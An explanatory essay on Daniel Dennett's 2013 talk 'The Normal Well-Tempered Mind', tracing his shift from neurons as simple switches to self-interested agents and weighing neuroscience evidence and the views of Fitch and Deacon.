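# Daniel Dennett's "The Normal Well-Tempered Mind" and his revised view of the brain as a computer

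## What Dennett withdrew and what he kept

*The Normal Well-Tempered Mind* is a fifty-minute talk by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who taught at Tufts University. Edge, a website where scientists and philosophers explain their work to general readers, published it with a transcript on 8 January 2013. Since the 1970s Dennett had held that the way to understand a mind is to break it into simpler minds, and those into simpler ones still, until a machine could do the work of each part. He began the talk by saying that this idea was "basically right" but that he had made "a big mistake" about the simplest parts, which he wanted to undo. He had treated the neuron, the signalling cell of the brain, as a simple switch, and had come to think of it as a small agent with interests of its own. That subject fills about two-fifths of the talk; the rest is on culture, free will and religion.

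In the same talk, Dennett still called the brain a computer. The role of the switch in the older theory helps explain how he could keep this view despite what he withdrew.

### The regress and the 1978 answer

A homunculus is an imagined "little person" inside the mind who does some of its work. Theories of mind can inadvertently require one. If seeing consists in having a picture of the world in the head, something has to look at the picture, and that seems to need the same power of sight the theory was meant to explain. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) generalised this difficulty and named it Hume's Problem, after the philosopher David Hume. Any adequate psychology of human behaviour must include representations in the head, such as images, maps or sentences. But something is a representation only for a user who understands it and has beliefs and goals, and such a user is a homunculus.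 Explaining the user's understanding then requires further representations and a further user, without end. Hume tried to do without the user by having each idea trigger the next through association, which in Dennett's judgement could never have worked.

Dennett's answer to the regress was to keep the homunculi but make them stupid. The regress is endless only if each homunculus has all of the ability it is meant to explain. If a team of narrower, more ignorant homunculi can produce that ability together, the explanation has made progress, and each member of the team can be explained the same way. Nizami's *Reductionism ad absurdum* (2017) argues that a homunculus needs a brain, which necessarily contains another homunculus, and concludes that Dennett never got rid of the regress. They differ on whether each brain must contain another homunculus, since Dennett claims that it can contain something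 less capable each time, so that the series can end.

His example was a programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English, such as "Did the man see the boy with the telescope?" At the first division, one subsystem recognises that this is a question, another tells subject from predicate, and another throws out irrelevant readings. This last subsystem has to decide whether the man or the boy had the telescope. It can divide the work among a set of clerks. One lists the possible readings, one looks up how well each fits the words, and one adds up the scores. The clerk at the bottom receives two totals and reports which is larger. That clerk doesn't know English or that anyone asked a question, and a machine can do the job.

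Near the top, the programmer talks freely of what a subsystem knows, wants or decides, but the description changes at lower levels. Dennett calls predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires the intentional stance. He illustrated it with two chess computers that play each other all night and improve as they go. By morning nobody knows what their programs are, but an opponent can still predict their moves, about as well as those of a human stranger, by assuming that they will make the most intelligent moves available. Such talk assumes intelligence that the theorist must then explain by showing how duller parts produce the clever behaviour. In AI, the test of that explanation is whether the program runs. A computer supplies no understanding of its own, so if the program works, none of its parts can still depend on an unexplained clever homunculus.

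The philosopher William Lycan called this strategy homuncular functionalism, as Gessell and De Brigard (2018) recount in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*. It was also a fair description of how AI researchers worked at the time. They designed explicit symbols, rules and flow charts from the top down, a style later called good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI. In his first book, in 1969, Dennett had scorned theories that replaced the little man in the brain with a committee, but he later called that scorn "a big mistake" in a footnote to *Brainstorms*, the same words he would use in 2013 about the neuron.

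### The logical neuron

In a computer, the series of homunculi ends at circuits that add and compare. Where it ends in a brain is a question for biology, and Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a young logician, seemed to have answered it in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). Their idealised cell, the logical neuron, has fixed wiring and either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. Some of its inputs excite it and others inhibit it. It fires when the number of active excitatory inputs reaches a fixed threshold and no inhibitory input is active.

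If such a unit has two excitatory inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2, it fires only when both are active, which is logical AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires when either or both are active, which is OR. If the threshold is 1 but B is inhibitory, the unit fires only when A is active and B is not. When A and B are binary digits, this happens exactly when A is larger than B, so for one-digit binary numbers a single logical neuron can do the job of the clerk at the bottom of Dennett's hierarchy.

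No single unit can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is active. If either input can make the unit fire alone, both together will also make it fire, and if one input is inhibitory, that input can never make the unit fire alone. Adding a second layer solves the problem. One unit computes "A and not B", another computes "B and not A", and a third, with a threshold of 1, fires if it receives a signal from either of them. The answer arrives one tick later than it would for AND or OR.

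McCulloch and Pitts proved that this kind of construction is general. One can describe the behaviour of any net without loops with a logical formula about earlier activity in its inputs. One can also build a net that obeys any such formula, provided the formula is false when no input is active, since without input nothing makes the neurons fire. Nets with loops can keep activity circulating and so hold traces of the past indefinitely. A net with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly the numbers that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised device that follows rules step by step, can compute, but without the tape it can compute only some of them. Dennett omitted this condition when he said in 2013 that these nets could in principle compute anything you wanted. Piccinini (2004) points out that other people were already doing mathematics on networks of neurons in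 1943. The novelty was the use of logic and Turing's notion of computation to explain how neurons work.

The logical neuron was close to an ideal place to stop the regress. The last homunculi in *Brainstorms* have only to remember whether to say yes or no when asked. A logical neuron does little else, and according to the theorems, enough of them, suitably wired, could make up the boxes higher in the chart. McCulloch and Pitts thought that the smallest unit of psychology could be "no less than the activity of a single neuron". In *If brains are computers, what kind of computers are they?*, a lecture at a conference in Oxford, Dennett (2013) recalled that he came across the logical neuron in about 1963, was "entranced", and decided that this had to be what a neuron was.

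McCulloch and Pitts were more careful. They knew that a real neuron's threshold shifts with use and that learning alters the net. They showed that a different net, made of units that never change, could match this behaviour, but added that neither of them considered the formal equivalence "a factual explanation". Their caution helps in judging what Dennett later withdrew. Biologists have since found that neurons do much that a switch does not. Gessell and De Brigard mention neurons that pass graded signals through direct physical links, and neurons that release transmitter into the surrounding space and so influence whole circuits at once. These findings are evidence against equating one cell with one switch, but the brain could still be a computer, because a large net of switches might reproduce what a complicated cell does. The findings also don't show that a neuron has interests, which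 is a further claim that needs a different kind of evidence.

### The switch and the hierarchy

In the 2013 talk, Dennett also withdrew the idea that brains have a chain of command like a commercial computer's, which is a separate point from his withdrawal about neurons. The standard design for a computer is the von Neumann machine, in which a memory holds both the program and the data, and a central processor carries out the stored instructions one after another. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and the historian Tara Abraham notes that the 1943 paper was significant for his later work. Dennett said that researchers first tried to make their models of the mind as much like von Neumann machines as possible, and that it did not work. Part of the trouble is that brains do very many things at once, but Dennett stressed the difference in control. In a commercial computer,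 the designers have decided from the top which part does what, and no part ever tries anything on its own.

Whether neurons are switches is a separate question from whether the brain is a hierarchy. A connectionist network, which consists of many simple units with adjustable links between them, has switch-like parts but no central controller. An army has a strict chain of command even though its parts are people rather than switches.

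Dennett doubted the hierarchy about twenty years before he publicly gave up the idea of the neuron as a simple switch. Dennett (1989), in *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, repeated a passage from a 1986 paper in which he complained, following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, that top-down models were too efficient. Every box in them has a function and no homunculus is idle. Such economy requires a designer who foresees the tasks in detail, and natural selection has no foresight. He compared the top-down model to a university that defines its posts, from provost down to teaching assistant, and then fills them, and evolution to a party organiser who gives whoever turns up whatever job seems worth doing. He still thought that the pyramid of homunculi had "many virtues", and even his 1978 version was not altogether orderly, since he wrote then that the homunculi of AI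 wrest control from each other and sometimes kill. Dennett (1991), in *Consciousness Explained*, has a section called "Bureaucracy versus Pandemonium". The blog Conscious Entities therefore had reason to read the 2013 talk as no radical departure for him, at least on the question of control.

By 2008 Dennett had also given up the idea of the neuron as a simple switch, so his 2013 admission was not his first. When Edge asked its contributors what they had changed their minds about, Dennett (2008) replied in *Competition in the brain* that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early". He regretted two words from *Brainstorms*, which match the two errors. "Committee" suggested clear reporting lines and an efficiency that he called profoundly unbiological. He regretted "machine" only in part. He insisted that a machine could still replace a neuron, but a neuron is a living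 machine that needs energy and raw materials to thrive, whereas a computer's circuits get their power whatever happens. From this he inferred that neurons compete.

If Dennett had stopped the regress a step too early, there had to be something below the neuron, but in 2008 he did not say what. In the Oxford lecture he placed the robots "down among the motor proteins", the molecules that move things about inside a cell. His 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, in a passage that Gessell and De Brigard quote, adds microtubules, part of the cell's internal scaffolding, and describes all such parts as "motiveless automata". So the regress still ends in mechanism, but now inside the neuron.

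Gessell and De Brigard, both former students of Dennett's, think that this extra step has more serious consequences than he recognised. In the 1978 scheme, descriptions refer less to wanting and knowing at each lower level, and not at all at the level of the neuron. In the new scheme, neurons must again be described in those terms, and a neuron's goals need not correspond to any box in the psychologist's chart. They imagine a network whose activity makes sense as predicting some property P, although no analysis of memory into its component tasks mentions P. A neuroscientist who looks in that network for an "encoder" or a "retriever" may find nothing that fits either description.

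Dennett's view that decomposition is "basically right" is easier to defend as a reply to Hume's Problem than as advice to neuroscientists. The reply still holds because it requires only that the parts become less capable and that the series stop, and a cell in search of energy is much less capable than a person. The objection is more serious for decomposition as a way of finding out how a brain works, because a chart drawn from the top down may not match anything in the tissue.

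### Whether he gave up the computer model

Popular accounts have made the revision sound larger than it was. Gizmodo asked in the headline of its report on the talk whether it was time to move past the idea that the brain is like a computer, although the article describes Dennett's view as that "computer" is accurate but insufficient. Kohn begins *Meme Streak*, a review of the 2017 book, by saying that Dennett has decided the mind is less like a computer than he used to imagine.

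Dennett continued to describe the brain as a computer. In 2008 he wrote that the intelligent control of an animal's behaviour is "still a computational process", and in 2013 he referred to the vision of the brain as a computer, "which I still champion". He also asked in 2008 why silicon should be any less suitable than organic molecules for a thing that cares about something. In 2017 he wrote that the material in computers is arranged in the wrong kind of hierarchies but is not itself the wrong kind of material. According to Gessell and De Brigard, however, he had held since 2003 that other materials could do a neuron's work in principle but probably not in practice.

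In the Oxford lecture, Dennett argued that brains are of course computers, because they take information in and give control out. He conceded that this was a very broad definition, and he was happy to count the shouting on a stock exchange floor as computation. Years earlier, in *The Computational Perspective*, Dennett (2001) had recommended ignoring the question of how to define "computational" altogether. When the term is used this broadly, hardly any discovery about neurons could count against the claim he kept, and Kohn's sentence is true of the computers that Kohn's readers own. Dennett still disagreed with critics such as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, who deny that brains are computers. In Oxford he granted that such critics are right about the cold, orderly machines made of mindless switches that they have in mind, but said they are wrong to suppose that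 there are no other kinds.

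## Neurons as self-interested agents

This five-step version of Dennett's case for self-interested neurons draws on the 2013 talk, his 2008 answer to Edge and the Oxford lecture, because he never set the case out as a formal argument.

Dennett begins his argument by pointing out that every cell in the human body descends from single-celled organisms that "fended for themselves" for about a billion years. Nobody disputes this, but it is as true of skin cells as of neurons.

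Dennett next argues that neurons have kept some of their ancestors' competence. Cells gave up much of it when they joined into larger bodies, a change he compares to domestication. As evidence that some remains, he pointed in Oxford to time-lapse films of neurons in a dish, which put out fine branches and draw them back as they make contact with other neurons.

Dennett also claims that a neuron has to work to survive. According to the talk, a neuron without work receives fewer neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond. As a result, it loses the receptors that detect them, which makes work even harder to get, and eventually it dies. In 2008, Dennett had described the stakes more broadly, as energy and raw materials, and had treated neuromodulators as a currency with which neurons "buy" influence in their networks.

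If neurons must work for their supplies, they will compete for connections and influence, and they can also form alliances. Dennett concludes that a mind that depends on shifting alliances has no guarantee of order, so ordinary sanity is an achievement, and this idea gave the talk its title. When one alliance gains control, the result may be an obsession or a delusion.

The argument depends most on the claim that neurons must earn a living. If they didn't have to, they might still have inherited many abilities, but they would have no reason to use them against each other. Biologists can test the claim because it is also about when cells die.

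### What "selfish" means here

Dennett recalls the biologist François Jacob's remark that the dream of every cell is to become two cells, but says that neurons aim to stay active and influential instead. He doesn't mean that they consciously want this. Neurons are relatives of yeast, he writes, and if they are conscious "then so is athlete's foot". Neurons don't divide, so they can't be selfish in Richard Dawkins's sense, in which genes are selfish because they copy themselves and the better copiers become more common. Their aim also separates them from cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense.

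A selfish neuron behaves in ways that tend to secure its own survival, supplies and influence. It may still serve the animal perfectly well, and a later theory shows how. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* starts from the fact that the brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight but uses 20 percent of its oxygen, and proposes that the balance between the energy a neuron takes in and the energy it spends shapes what it does. In a follow-up under the same title, the theory's proponents suggest that a neuron deals only with its own energy budget and, with luck, solves the animal's problems in the process. In 2008 Dennett likewise described neurons as "good team players". The "anarchy" and warring factions he described in 2013 require the stronger claim that the interests of the neuron and the person sometimes diverge.

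Dennett took the phrase "selfish neurons" from Sebastian Seung, a neuroscientist then at MIT, who had used it in a keynote lecture to the Society for Neuroscience. Seung had already written of "hedonistic synapses" in 2003. A synapse is the junction where one neuron signals to another, and it often fails to transmit. In Seung's model, a synapse becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before a reward signal reached the whole network. The model explains how reward-seeking parts could make a network learn, but the only consequence for a synapse that earns no reward is that it stays as it is.

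Dennett also credits the evolutionary biologist David Haig, who has written about conflict between the genes a person inherits from the mother and those from the father. Dennett says that psychological anomalies can follow if the two sets get out of balance. But every neuron contains both sets, so this conflict occurs within cells rather than between them. Haig's work makes it less strange to suppose that one person contains conflicting interests, but it gives no reason to think those interests belong to neurons.

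### The fingers and the blindfold

Dennett cited plasticity, the brain's capacity to give its tissue new work, as evidence. In one of his two examples, the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich sewed two of a monkey's fingers together. In Dennett's account, the patches of cortex for those fingers shrank, which freed tissue for other uses, and they soon recovered once the sutures came out. But when Merzenich and his colleagues published the experiment, on owl monkeys, in 1988, their main result was that the sharp border between the two fingers' patches had disappeared after several months. The joined fingers now received most sensations at the same moment, and inputs that arrive together tend to end up on the same cells. This would happen because of the timing of the inputs, whether or not idle neurons starved.

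Dennett's other example was work by Alvaro Pascual-Leone. Dennett said that people wore blindfolds for eight weeks and their visual cortex began adapting to touch. In the published study, *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* (Merabet, Hamilton, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2008), the blindfolds stayed on for five days. The study randomly assigned 47 sighted adults to a blindfolded group or a control group. Everyone had four to six hours of Braille lessons a day and two hours of touch games. The controls wore blindfolds only for training and tests.

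On the fifth day, brushing the fingers produced more activity in the visual cortex of the blindfolded group than in that of the controls. The researchers saw no such difference on the first or third day, or 24 hours after the blindfolds came off. In 15 other subjects, they briefly disrupted the visual cortex with magnetic pulses. The error rate in telling Braille characters apart rose from about 21 to 29 percent among the blindfolded but did not change significantly among the controls. A day after the blindfolds came off, the pulses had no significant effect on either group.

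Dennett was therefore right that the visual cortex can take up touch, but wrong about how long this takes. The speed of the change is hard to reconcile with his explanation. Merabet and colleagues think that the connections were already there and that vision normally suppresses them. Their laboratory had also seen the visual cortex respond to touch after only 40 to 60 minutes of blindfolding, which leaves little time for a neuron to lose one job and find another. The visual cells were not idle either, since most of the blindfolded subjects had vivid visual hallucinations after a day or two, around the time when their visual cortex was most excitable.

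Dennett could reply that cells which grow more excitable when their input stops are looking for work. But a simple feedback rule that keeps each cell near its usual level of activity would also make them more excitable. Longer training may do more than unmask old connections. In *Structural reorganization of the early visual cortex following Braille training*, Bola, Siuda-Krzywicka and colleagues (2017) report changes in the tissue itself in sighted adults. Dennett is still right that a model of the brain which can't reorganise itself has a major defect, but these experiments don't favour self-interest over other explanations of how the brain reorganises.

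### Complicated cells

Many recent studies examine how much computing a single neuron can do. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; final version 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London trained artificial networks to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron. They needed a network seven layers deep to match it accurately.

Much of this power comes from the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) describes single cortical neurons as general-purpose computing units and finds that they perform much worse without the dendrites' structure or nonlinear responses. In August 2026, Scientific American reported evidence from living animals that dendrites compute on their own. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* rates human cells as significantly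 more complex than those of rats, mainly because of the size and branching of their dendrites and the receptors on them. BFHU's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026) announced the study's journal publication in July.

However, according to Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026), simple interactions, in which one input drives one output, account for up to 90 percent of a neuron's activity. Both findings could be true, since a cell capable of elaborate computation might still act as a simple relay most of the time.

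Whether a neuron is more like a switch or a seven-layer network hardly matters to Dennett's argument, because the network is a much better computer but has no more interest in its own survival. *The Neuron as a Direct Data-Driven Controller* (2024) proposes a model closer to the self-interested neuron he describes. In that model, a neuron learns how its output affects its later inputs, so it can steer those inputs as well as predict them. This gives the neuron a modest goal, but it loses nothing if it fails, and the model establishes only that real neurons could work this way.

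### Which neurons live and which die

The loss of neurons in newborn mice is evidence that a neuron's survival is not guaranteed. *Pyramidal cell regulation of interneuron survival sculpts cortical networks* (Wong, Bercsenyi and colleagues, 2018) reports cell counts from the growing cortex. About 12 percent of the pyramidal cells, which excite other neurons, disappeared between the second and fifth days after birth, and about 30 percent of the interneurons, which inhibit other neurons, disappeared between the fifth and tenth.

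The team then watched 171 interneurons in three living pups from the seventh day to the eighth. The 18 that died had been less active beforehand than the 153 that survived. The difference was real but modest. If one cell were picked at random from each group, the survivor would have been the more active about 65 percent of the time. Activity also affected survival. More interneurons survived when the researchers stimulated the pyramidal cells during the critical days, and fewer survived when they quietened those cells.

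This is quite close to Dennett's picture of neurons that die for lack of work. One case even involves serotonin, a neuromodulator. Wong (2025), in *Activity-dependent regulation of cortical cell numbers*, reviews experiments first described in *Serotonergic regulation of bipolar cell survival in the developing cerebral cortex*. Normally, more bipolar cells, a kind of interneuron, survive when pyramidal cells are more active. That benefit largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the pyramidal cells from taking up serotonin.

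But all this happens within a few days. When Wong and colleagues stimulated or quietened the pyramidal cells between the tenth and thirteenth days, the number of interneurons did not change. Wong generalises that changes in activity have little effect on the number of cells outside short windows of development. Dennett was describing adult brains, and for most of the adult cortex these studies give no sign that a neuron dies after losing its function.

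To show that neurons compete, an experimenter has to show that a cell's fate depends on how its rivals are doing. Death from lack of input doesn't show this, because the cell might have died however its neighbours fared. *Neural cell competition sculpting brain from cradle to grave* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of competition in the cerebellum. When only a few of its large Purkinje cells lack a certain receptor, their dendrites stay stunted, but when all of them lack it, their dendrites grow normally. These cells are competing, though for connections rather than survival.

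The best example of neurons competing to survive comes from clusters of neurons outside the brain. Those that reach their target tissue get more of a protein called nerve growth factor, which leads them to make more receptors for it and to release signals that kill their neighbours. This closely resembles Dennett's loop of supplies and receptors, with a growth factor in place of neuromodulators. For the developing cortex, however, Li and colleagues conclude that direct evidence of such competition "remains lacking". In *Intrinsically determined cell death of developing cortical interneurons*, transplanted interneurons that lacked the receptor for another growth factor survived about as well as normal ones. If the cells were competing for that factor, those without the receptor should have survived less well. The study did not settle whether interneurons compete for survival signals from other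 interneurons or die on a schedule of their own.

*Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter cortical interneuron subtypes* (January 2026) complicates the idea that a neuron's survival depends on its activity. It confirms that pyramidal cells help their partner interneurons survive, but finds that this doesn't depend on ordinary electrical signalling at synapses. When one class of pyramidal cell was missing, some interneurons died at a different rate, and others changed into a different subtype.

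In adults, the strongest evidence comes from the hippocampus, one of two regions where the mammalian brain keeps making neurons. *Enhanced plasticity of mature granule cells reduces survival of newborn neurons* reports that fewer new cells survived in mice whose older cells had extra capacity to form connections, as one would expect if old and new cells compete for partners. But the new cells don't seem to drive out the old. *Competition from newborn granule cells does not drive axonal retraction* reports that they are not why silenced older cells withdraw their output fibres. In the other region, which serves smell, even the amount of cell death is disputed. *Adult Neurogenesis Reconciles Flexibility and Stability of Olfactory Perceptual Memory* notes that recent work found very little under standard laboratory conditions.

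This evidence supports a narrower claim than Dennett's. Neurons compete for connections, and the survival of some young neurons depends on what they receive from other cells. It is still a conjecture that the adult cortex is full of cells struggling to stay alive.

### Feral neurons

Dennett also proposed an idea he called "wild", which could be false even if everything above is true. Pigs and sheep that escape from farms recover many wild traits within a few generations. Dennett said in Oxford that this happens because domestication had switched off the genes for those traits without erasing them. He suggests that a small genetic change may similarly have made some neurons "a little bit feral", perhaps only in humans and perhaps only in the cortex.

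On this view, culture favoured the change. A meme is a unit of culture, such as a word, that spreads as people copy it. Once human brains had begun to take in memes, more adventurous neurons would have given those memes a better place to compete. Dennett thought that this might explain human creativity, but that it might also bring a greater risk of mental illness. He said of the whole speculation, including the selfish neurons, that he would be "thrilled if 20 percent of it was right".

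The conjecture would gain support if geneticists found a change in the human lineage that makes cortical neurons more exploratory than a chimpanzee's, especially if the change dates from when culture was taking hold. Biologists could test for this difference by growing human and chimpanzee neurons side by side. The conjecture would be much weaker if neurons competed just as hard in animals without much culture. The evidence so far tends to suggest that they do, since the clearest cases of rivalry come from rodents, and one of Dennett's own examples of plasticity involved a monkey. The finding that human neurons are more complex than those of rats gives him little support, because it concerns computing power rather than independence, and the relevant comparison is with chimpanzees.

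Dennett describes memes as data structures, and William Benzon, who writes on culture and the brain, asked how data structures could marshal neurons that have gone wild. Neurons in different brains would also somehow have to agree on what counts as the same word. Dennett could answer that a meme can influence neurons without commanding them, just as a price changes what traders do because ignoring it costs them money. If adults respond warmly when a child uses a word as they do, the neurons that helped to produce it may gain from the reward. But this answer explains the learning by the adults' responses and the reward system. Tame neurons with adjustable synapses could learn the word in the same way, so the answer defends memes without showing that feral neurons are needed.

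### Selection, agency and levels

Natural selection produces self-interested things when some variants leave more descendants than others. In an online discussion, *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, one commenter objected that neurons undergo too little selection within a lifetime for this to matter much. For example, the 30 percent of mouse interneurons that die are lost in a single round of selection, and the survivors leave no offspring. This can remove unsuitable cells, but it can't develop a talent over generations.

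Dennett's best reply is that neurons inherited their talents from single-celled ancestors, and evolution kept those talents because they benefit animals. The reply works, but it gives no reason to expect neurons to act against the person they belong to. Another commenter in the same discussion said that Dennett's account of plasticity contains no example of a neuron doing so.

That commenter also thought that talk of agents explains nothing. A red-black tree, a data structure used in computer science, evens out its branches when one grows too long. The program does this by following local rules that don't involve length, though the result looks purposeful. The brain might share out its work in a similar way. In a conversation recorded by Challenger in *Cognition all the way down*, Dennett answers that talk of agents helps researchers find mechanisms. They can ask what a system detects and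 then try to trick it, because its mistakes show what information it uses. By that standard, the idea of a selfish neuron is useful when it suggests an experiment that nobody would otherwise have tried, but it adds little once the mechanism is known. For example, Wong and colleagues traced the death of interneurons to PTEN, a protein that blocks a survival signal and becomes less abundant when pyramidal cells are active. Once we know this, saying that the neurons want work doesn't help us predict anything more about them.

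Gessell and De Brigard grant Dennett that neurons are agents, but object that a neuron's goals may not match any of the mental functions psychologists identify. Researchers could then end up with several plausible but incompatible ways of matching mental functions to brain tissue. One can reply that economists face the same situation. A baker bakes to cover rent and wages, which need not appear in an account of how a city feeds itself, yet both explanations are true and prices connect them. Dennett would need to find what plays the role of prices in the brain. In 2008 he suggested neuromodulators, but the evidence on survival supports that suggestion only slightly.

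### Cells in the rest of the body

In 2008 Dennett distinguished sharply between neurons and most other cells, calling those other cells "willing slaves" and comparing them to sterile worker ants. In 2020 he and Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts, published an essay in which they attribute agency to cells of every kind. In Challenger's conversation with them, Levin says there is no harsh dividing line between neurons and other cells.

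Levin's laboratory scrambled the faces of tadpoles, putting the eyes and nostrils in the wrong places. Most still grew into largely normal frogs because the parts moved along new paths to the right positions. His group also altered the electrical pattern across a flatworm's cells without changing its genes. When the researchers then cut off the worm's head and tail, the middle piece grew two heads, and it did so again after later cuts.

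Agents can be docile, since even a willing slave is an agent. The cells of a tadpole's face are competent and flexible, and they all work towards the same face. In this respect the essay extends Dennett's earlier claims about the competence of neurons without addressing his claims about their selfishness. But Levin also told Challenger that organs in an embryo compete for energy and information, and Dennett agreed that opposed processes are at work at every level of biology, down to the cell. He added that the body's trillions of cells "have different agendas", which in 2008 he had said only of neurons.

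## What Dennett took from Fitch and Deacon

In Oxford in the autumn of 2013, Dennett connected his idea that neurons are self-interested with the work of Tecumseh Fitch, a biologist who studies the evolution of cognition, and Terrence Deacon, an anthropologist and neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Neither name appears in the published transcript of the Edge talk, from January of that year.

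Deacon can't have started Dennett's change of mind, because Dennett announced it in 2008 and reviews of Deacon's book *Incomplete Nature* appeared in November 2011. *Neuronal marketplace* (2008), a blog post of 1 May that year, quotes the announcement at length.

Fitch's influence is harder to judge. His paper on the goals of living cells came out in March 2008, two months after Edge published Dennett's answer. Dennett could have seen a draft, but he didn't need one, since the answer already describes yeast and other single-celled relatives of neurons as "mindless but intentional". He was discussing Fitch's paper by the Oxford lecture at the latest. Judging by these dates, Fitch mainly gave Dennett a better argument for something he already believed, while Deacon raised a doubt that was new to him.

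### Fitch's goal-directed cell

Intentionality is the property of being about something or directed at a goal. A road sign with a leaping deer on it is about deer only because drivers and highway engineers take it that way. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. Many of them, including John Searle, think it must ultimately come from things with intrinsic intentionality, which they have by themselves. The usual candidates are human thoughts.

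Dennett denied that anything has intrinsic intentionality. In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", an essay from the late 1980s, he imagined someone who wants to live until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to guard their frozen body. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and deal with rivals for centuries, without advice from its owner. Dennett argued that human bodies are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection built them to carry genes into the future. If the robot only borrows its aims from its owner, as a believer in intrinsic intentionality will say, then human aims are borrowed too.

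Fitch (2008), in *Nano-intentionality*, defends intrinsic intentionality but looks for it in single cells, far below the level of human thought. A normal eukaryotic cell, the nucleated kind found in animals, plants and fungi, can rearrange its material in response to damage, the location of nutrients, or other events. The response depends on the cell's individual history and tends to keep the cell alive. Fitch calls this capacity nano-intentionality, a microscopic form of aboutness.

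According to Fitch, no existing computer or computer part has this capacity. In *Toward a computational framework for cognitive biology* (2014), he describes neurons as living matter that modifies itself, and transistors as "etched and fixed". This contrast holds if it is about what starts a physical change and what the change is good for. Computers also change physically, since storing a number alters the state of a memory chip, and engineers make chips whose connections they can reset. But a program or an engineer starts these changes, and a scratched chip doesn't rearrange itself around the scratch.

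Fitch admits that the capacity a cell shows when it mends its membrane is "vastly simpler" than human intentionality. He claims that it is a necessary building block, because the neurons that make up brains have it. But he also says that most other cells in the body have it, and organs such as the liver don't think. The difference must therefore lie largely in how neurons are connected and what signals they exchange, which is the kind of explanation Dennett had always offered. It is also unclear why the building block is necessary, since nobody has shown that aboutness in cells adds up to aboutness in a mind the way the weight of bricks adds up to the weight of a wall.

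In Oxford, Dennett said that Fitch's paper looks like a criticism of him but has a "more fruitful reading". This is fair on the question of where goals come from. Dennett rejected the idea of an intrinsic intentionality that has no further explanation, whereas Fitch calls his version thoroughly materialistic and says that evolution produced it. If so, a neuron gets its goals from natural selection much as the robot gets its goals from the sleeper, and the two men disagree mostly about whether "intrinsic" is a good word for the result.

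Dennett's reading is less fair to how Fitch uses nano-intentionality. Fitch presents it as a clear difference between brains and today's computers, and as a way out of a "philosophical quagmire" that faces information-processing models of the mind. Treating it merely as a friendly amendment ignores that half of the paper. But Fitch wrote "existing" computers, which leaves room for a machine that could rebuild itself, and Dennett's imaginary robot would presumably have to be one.

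The idea also helps Dennett with Hume's Problem. Unlike the clerks at the bottom of his 1978 hierarchy, who had no stake in the answer, a cell has at least its own survival at stake. It is still simple enough that biologists can hope to explain it by its molecules.

### Deacon on information and energy

Dennett described Deacon in Oxford as the most thought-provoking critic of the computer model he had met lately. He set out Deacon's case in his own words, and warned the audience that he was not quoting. One can put it as follows:

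1. Claude Shannon's theory of information takes for granted a sender and a receiver who cooperate and share a code.
2. A theory of the mind has to explain such users of information, and a computer can't stand in for them.
3. It can't because researchers separated information from thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder, and so left out how a system captures energy, repairs itself and reproduces.
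4. What they build is therefore parasitic: it depends on a user for energy, upkeep, interpretation and purpose.
5. A parasitic system has the wrong architecture for a mind, and nobody can put that right by adding self-repair later.

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, measured information by how much uncertainty a message removes, regardless of what the message means. If a source chooses among messages with probabilities p, the average information per message, in bits, is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Eight equally likely messages give 3 bits each. Two messages with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an average of only about 0.47 bits per message, because the receiver can usually guess which one will come.

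Dennett reports Deacon's objection that the sender and receiver in this scheme are undischarged homunculi. This is true of Shannon's diagram of communication but not of his mathematics, which applies to any two things that vary together. If a tree is equally likely to be any of 64 ages, and its rings reveal the age exactly, then the rings carry 6 bits of information about its age without a sender or an agreed code. But this doesn't help a theory of the mind much. As the philosopher Jerry Fodor points out in his review of *Incomplete Nature* for the London Review of Books, a tree's rings indicate its age without being about its age. Shannon's measure can do without homunculi only if it leaves out meaning. Dennett conceded this to his Oxford audience, and complained that many cognitive scientists talk freely of information as if Shannon's work justified it.

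Dennett had assumed all along that a computer could play the receiver. He said that economists can replace a sales clerk with a vending machine and lose nothing, and he saw no reason not to replace Shannon's human agents with artificial ones. But a vending machine can't restock itself, and it has no use for the money. The blog post *Getting things clear* (2011) quotes a Wall Street Journal review in which Raymond Tallis, a critic of computational theories of the mind, cites Deacon's remark that a computer's apparent agency "is just the displaced agency of some human designer". The word "just" is a problem because Dennett's story of the sleeper and the robot applies here too. If natural selection designed people, then by the same reasoning their agency is also displaced. Deacon therefore has to say what makes organisms' agency their own, and his answer is that they maintain themselves.

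In *Incomplete Nature*, Deacon describes a hypothetical molecular system, which he calls an autogen. A few molecules speed up each other's formation, and a by-product of the reaction assembles itself into a shell around them. If the shell breaks in a place with enough raw material, the reaction starts again and makes a new shell. Nobody outside repairs it or decides what the repair is for. The autogen makes it plausible that something very simple can have a goal of sorts. But an autogen doesn't think, so the example can't show whether anything that thinks must also repair itself.

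Deacon also ties information to energy more directly. He argues that a physical medium can carry information about something outside it only because outside things can do work on it, as light does on photographic film. This seems right, but film doesn't repair itself either, so the argument links information to thermodynamics without linking it to metabolism.

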